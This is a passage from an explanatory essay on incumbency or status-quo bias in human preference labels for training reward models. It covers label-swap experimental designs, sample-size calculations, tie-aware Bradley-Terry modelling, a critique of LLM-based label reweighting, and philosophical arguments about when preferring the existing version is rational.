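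To score the edit arm, other people compare each draft with its edited version, in random order and without knowing which came first. If they prefer the edited version only 75% of the time, the usual assumption that edits are improvements is wrong for about a quarter of the pairs. When an annotator leaves a draft unchanged, raters can compare it with another annotator's edit of it. If they clearly prefer the edit, the first annotator probably missed a worthwhile improvement.

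Blind raters can also compare the final texts that began as A with those that began as B. Suppose A wins 60% of fresh pairs. If the texts that began as A also win 60% of the time, editing has not narrowed the gap, and the final quality still depends on which draft the annotator started from.

### How many judgments it takes

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. If A's share is p₁ in one arm and p₂ in another, each arm then needs about

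n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| Shares to tell apart | Comparison | Judgments per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 59% and 41% | A incumbent, B incumbent | 117 |
| 52% and 48% | A incumbent, B incumbent | 2,450 |
| 59% and 50% | A incumbent, fresh pair | 480 |
| 52% and 50% | A incumbent, fresh pair | 9,800 |

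Finding out whether the label matters therefore takes about a quarter as many judgments as finding out which of the two labels is responsible. The figures assume that everyone picks a winner and that the responses are equally good. If γ is 0.36 and one response would win 90% of fresh pairs, the label shifts that response's share by less than 7 points, and each arm needs about 330 judgments instead of 117.

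The formula also treats every judgment as independent, which is wrong if one person makes many of them. An annotator who always keeps the existing answer may add 20 judgments in its favor, but they all reflect the same habit. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are. With 20 judgments each and ρ at 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so a sample size of 117 becomes about 230 and one of 2,450 becomes about 4,800. Beck and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.25 to plan their emissions experiment. Recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people for more judgments.

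The test should use many varied pairs. Using the same pairs in every arm keeps the comparison fair, but 117 judgments per arm on a single pair about floating ice would show only how the label affects that pair.

### Asking the same person twice

A cheaper design has each annotator judge a pair twice, some days apart, with the labels swapped. Here are invented results for 100 annotators:

| | Chose A when B was the incumbent | Chose B when B was the incumbent |
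|---|---|---|
| **Chose A when A was the incumbent** | 44 | 24 |
| **Chose B when A was the incumbent** | 8 | 24 |

A got 68 votes as the incumbent and 52 as the challenger, so the effect is again 16 points. Among the people who changed their choice, 24 picked the incumbent both times and 8 picked the challenger both times, which also gives a difference of 16. If 32% of people change their choice, as in the three-day study of chatbot responses, about 75 people judging a pair twice could detect an 18-point effect with 150 judgments instead of 234.

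Some annotators will remember their first answer and repeat it, which hides part of the effect. Others won't come back. Only 39% of the people Beck and colleagues invited from an earlier survey completed the annotation task a week later, and the researchers had to recruit new participants.

Developers could also use swapped repeats to clean up training data, at twice the cost per pair. Averaging everyone's two choices gets closer to what people would choose without labels than keeping only the people who chose the same response both times. Here, averaging gives A 60%, while keeping only the consistent people gives it 65% (44 votes out of 68). Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every pair is too expensive and suggest repeating a small subset, though they say nobody knows how small it can be. Wu also recommends consistency checks and suggests that annotators state their criteria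 before they choose, but did not test either idea.

### Changing the screen

The simplest remedy is to hide which response is older. This has almost no downside when paid annotators compare two stored responses, unless the existing one has passed a check they should know about. It doesn't work for a user who has just regenerated a response, because that user has already read the old one. The developer could show both responses to other people without saying which is older, but they would know less about what the user wanted.

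If the label has to stay, the developer can assign it to one of the responses at random, so that its effect mostly averages out. This can work with paid annotators if the instructions explain that "current answer" is a role in the task. In a real product, it would usually mean lying to users by telling them that a text they have never seen is their current answer.

It is hard to equalise the effort of accepting and rejecting an answer. In the emissions experiment, people caught more errors when disagreeing took less work, but they also rejected more correct figures. A developer could instead make accepting take more work, for example by asking for a one-sentence reason each time. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves judgments.

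A "same" button stops people from using the label to break ties. The cost is fewer usable pairs, and some annotators may press it to avoid a hard decision. Ai and colleagues kept ties in their data and used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for them. Let d be the score difference plus the effects of label and position. Then

P(A) = e^d / (e^d + 1 + νe^(d/2))

P(same) = νe^(d/2) / (e^d + 1 + νe^(d/2))

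and B gets the rest. The larger ν (nu) is, the more often people call a tie.

A developer who uses this model should let ν differ between labelled and unlabelled screens. The invented fresh pair split 45% for A, 20% "same" and 35% for B, which gives a ν of 0.50. If labelling A as the incumbent turned some votes for B into ties (45% A, 33% "same", 22% B), ν would rise to 1.05 and γ would be 0.46. If it turned ties into votes for A (58% A, 7% "same", 35% B), ν would fall to 0.16 and γ would be 0.25. Using a single ν for all screens would make these two effects harder to tell apart. Ai and colleagues fitted the model separately for marked and unmarked advertisements.

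### Recording the label and fitting γ

With little effort, the developer can add a column to the dataset recording which response was presented as the existing one. The developer can then include γ, the effect of that presentation, when training the reward model and leave it out when scoring new responses. This works only if the comparisons vary enough to separate γ from the quality of the responses.

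Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* exactly how much variation in presentation is enough to measure the effect. They study position effects in AI judges, but the algebra is the same for a label. The easiest way to get enough variation is to show some pairs with the label on each response in turn. Another way is to compare several responses in a loop, provided the labels don't cancel out around it.

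Suppose a developer compares three generations of a model with one another and always presents the older one as the incumbent. If the three are equally good and γ is 0.36, the older model wins 59% of votes in each pairing. Quality alone can't explain this pattern. If the oldest model were 0.36 better than the middle one, and the middle one 0.36 better than the newest, the oldest should beat the newest 67% of the time. The developer can estimate γ from the 8-point shortfall. A developer who has only compared new models with a single old one can't do this, because the new models were never compared with one another.

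The loop is a clever way to use old data, but it depends on the Bradley–Terry formula being exactly right and on the label giving the same advantage in all three comparisons. If people distrust very old models, the estimate will be off, so it is safer to use pairs shown both ways round.

If a developer averages the two results for such pairs instead of fitting γ, the averages generally won't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry scores, as Cai and colleagues show. This hardly matters when γ is 0.36, but when γ is 2, a response that would get 70% of the votes without the effect would average only 59%.

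### Can a language model spot the biased labels?

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the screen alone and try to correct the labels afterwards. A language model reads the request, the two responses and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The training penalty for that label becomes

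−log σ(w × (r(chosen) − r(rejected))), where w = σ(k(θ − D))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ (theta) was 0.4. A choice with a D of 0.2 therefore gets a weight of almost 1, and one with a D of 0.5 gets about 0.05.

They tested this on a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. No human annotators took part, and in the main test three out of four simulated labels favoured the biased answer. The small language model they used answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training, 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% after training with the weights.

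This is a large improvement, but because three-quarters of the labels were wrong, it had to come from the judge's opinion of the answers. The results for different biases fit this explanation. The weights raised the share of correct answers by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

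The method could not detect an incumbency effect from the text alone. Its questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, whose status quo test names the current option in the scenario, so a judge can read it. On an annotation screen, the label is outside the request and the responses. If one annotator picks A when A is marked as the current answer and another picks A when B is marked, the judge receives identical inputs and must weight both choices equally.

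Telling the judge which response had the label wouldn't solve the problem. In the invented results above, 68 people chose A when it was the incumbent, and 24 of them would have chosen B with the labels swapped, but nothing in the two texts identifies those 24 people.

Treating every vote for the incumbent as suspect could do more harm than the bias. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the one always labelled as the incumbent wins 59% of the votes. The reward model would then score the incumbent 0.36 points too high. If the judge cut the weight of every win for the incumbent to 0.05, the model would instead score the challenger about 3.2 points too high. A weight of about 0.7 would balance the two responses, but the developer would need to know γ, the size of the bias, to calculate that weight, and could then fit γ instead.

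Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences can be paternalistic. They defend it for biases where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally, but favouring an existing answer is not always irrational.

### When the existing version deserves an advantage

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to improve a 30-page manual that a company already prints and teaches from. Every change makes work, because staff have to relearn the procedure, page references stop working and someone has to check the new text for mistakes. If the user prefers the existing wording to something slightly better written, that is a real preference, and a chatbot that edits documents should learn it. These reasons for keeping the existing text don't apply to a choice between two new explanations of why ice floats, because nobody has used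 either one and replacing one with the other takes one click.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check whether someone has a good reason for preferring things as they are. For example, many people think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, and most of them would say the same about lowering it. Anyone who holds both views must believe that the present level is about the best one. Only a few values of any quantity can be better than the values on both sides of them, so Bostrom and Ord think that people who believe this should explain why. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely cause of their belief.

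The same test can apply to an annotator. Suppose the existing explanation of floating ice is 200 words, and the annotator rejects good versions of 150 and 250 words. Perhaps 200 words is the best length for a ten-year-old. But suppose a coin toss had made the 150-word version the existing one. If the annotator would then have rejected the 200-word version, length can't be the reason.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several reasons to keep things as they are that could pass the test. Evolution may have tuned a trait such as the size of the heart, and an author may likewise have tuned a manual over many revisions. The work of changing can outweigh the benefit, as it might if the United States switched to metric units. A change can also risk making things much worse. These reasons apply much better to the manual than to the explanation of ice, because text that a chatbot has just produced has no history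 of revision and nothing depends on it yet.

People can easily exaggerate the trouble of making a change, so Bostrom and Ord add a second test, in which the change happens by itself. Suppose the user refuses to cut the manual from 30 pages to 20. Then a new law requires ten pages of safety notices, and the user cuts ten other pages to stay at 30. Years later the law lapses and the notices come out, leaving 20 pages. If the user wouldn't write ten new pages to get back to 30, then 20 pages was probably acceptable all along, and only the trouble of making the cut could have justified the original refusal.

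Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defends some preferences that Bostrom and Ord would consider suspect. Nebel builds on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. For example, people who love someone would not want to exchange that person for someone with slightly better qualities. Nebel thinks the same can be true of works of art, institutions and traditions, although the reason to preserve them can be outweighed.

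On this view, users can reasonably keep their own clumsy sentence in a wedding speech when the chatbot offers a smoother one. But the principle gives little reason to keep a chatbot's first answer about ice, because nobody values that answer for its own sake. Nebel also doesn't extend the principle to everything familiar. In one example, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road with no downside, and Nebel reports that many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side.

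Swapping the labels can therefore show that people favour the existing option, but not that they are wrong to. Nebel argues that status quo bias is sometimes rational, even though he accepts that a preference is good evidence of the bias if it would vanish once the option was no longer the status quo. Blind comparisons are also limited, because they can miss reasons people have for keeping what they already have. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with New Coke, which had done much better in blind taste tests. According to Nebel, customers objected because the company had withdrawn the old drink, and the blind tests hadn't measured how people would react to that. Blind raters can judge two explanations of ice well, but users have to judge changes to their own documents.

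In training, developers can treat document editing differently from factual questions. When a chatbot edits a document, developers should include that document in the request the reward model reads, so the reward model can learn that users value their own wording when there is some to keep. The order of answers to a factual question should not affect what the reward model learns.

A standard reply that a customer-service team has used for years is an intermediate case. The developer could ask the team which reply they would choose if switching took no money or effort. This would rule out the practical burden of switching as a reason, but if the team still chose the old reply, the developer wouldn't know whether they valued its wording or just favoured what they already had.
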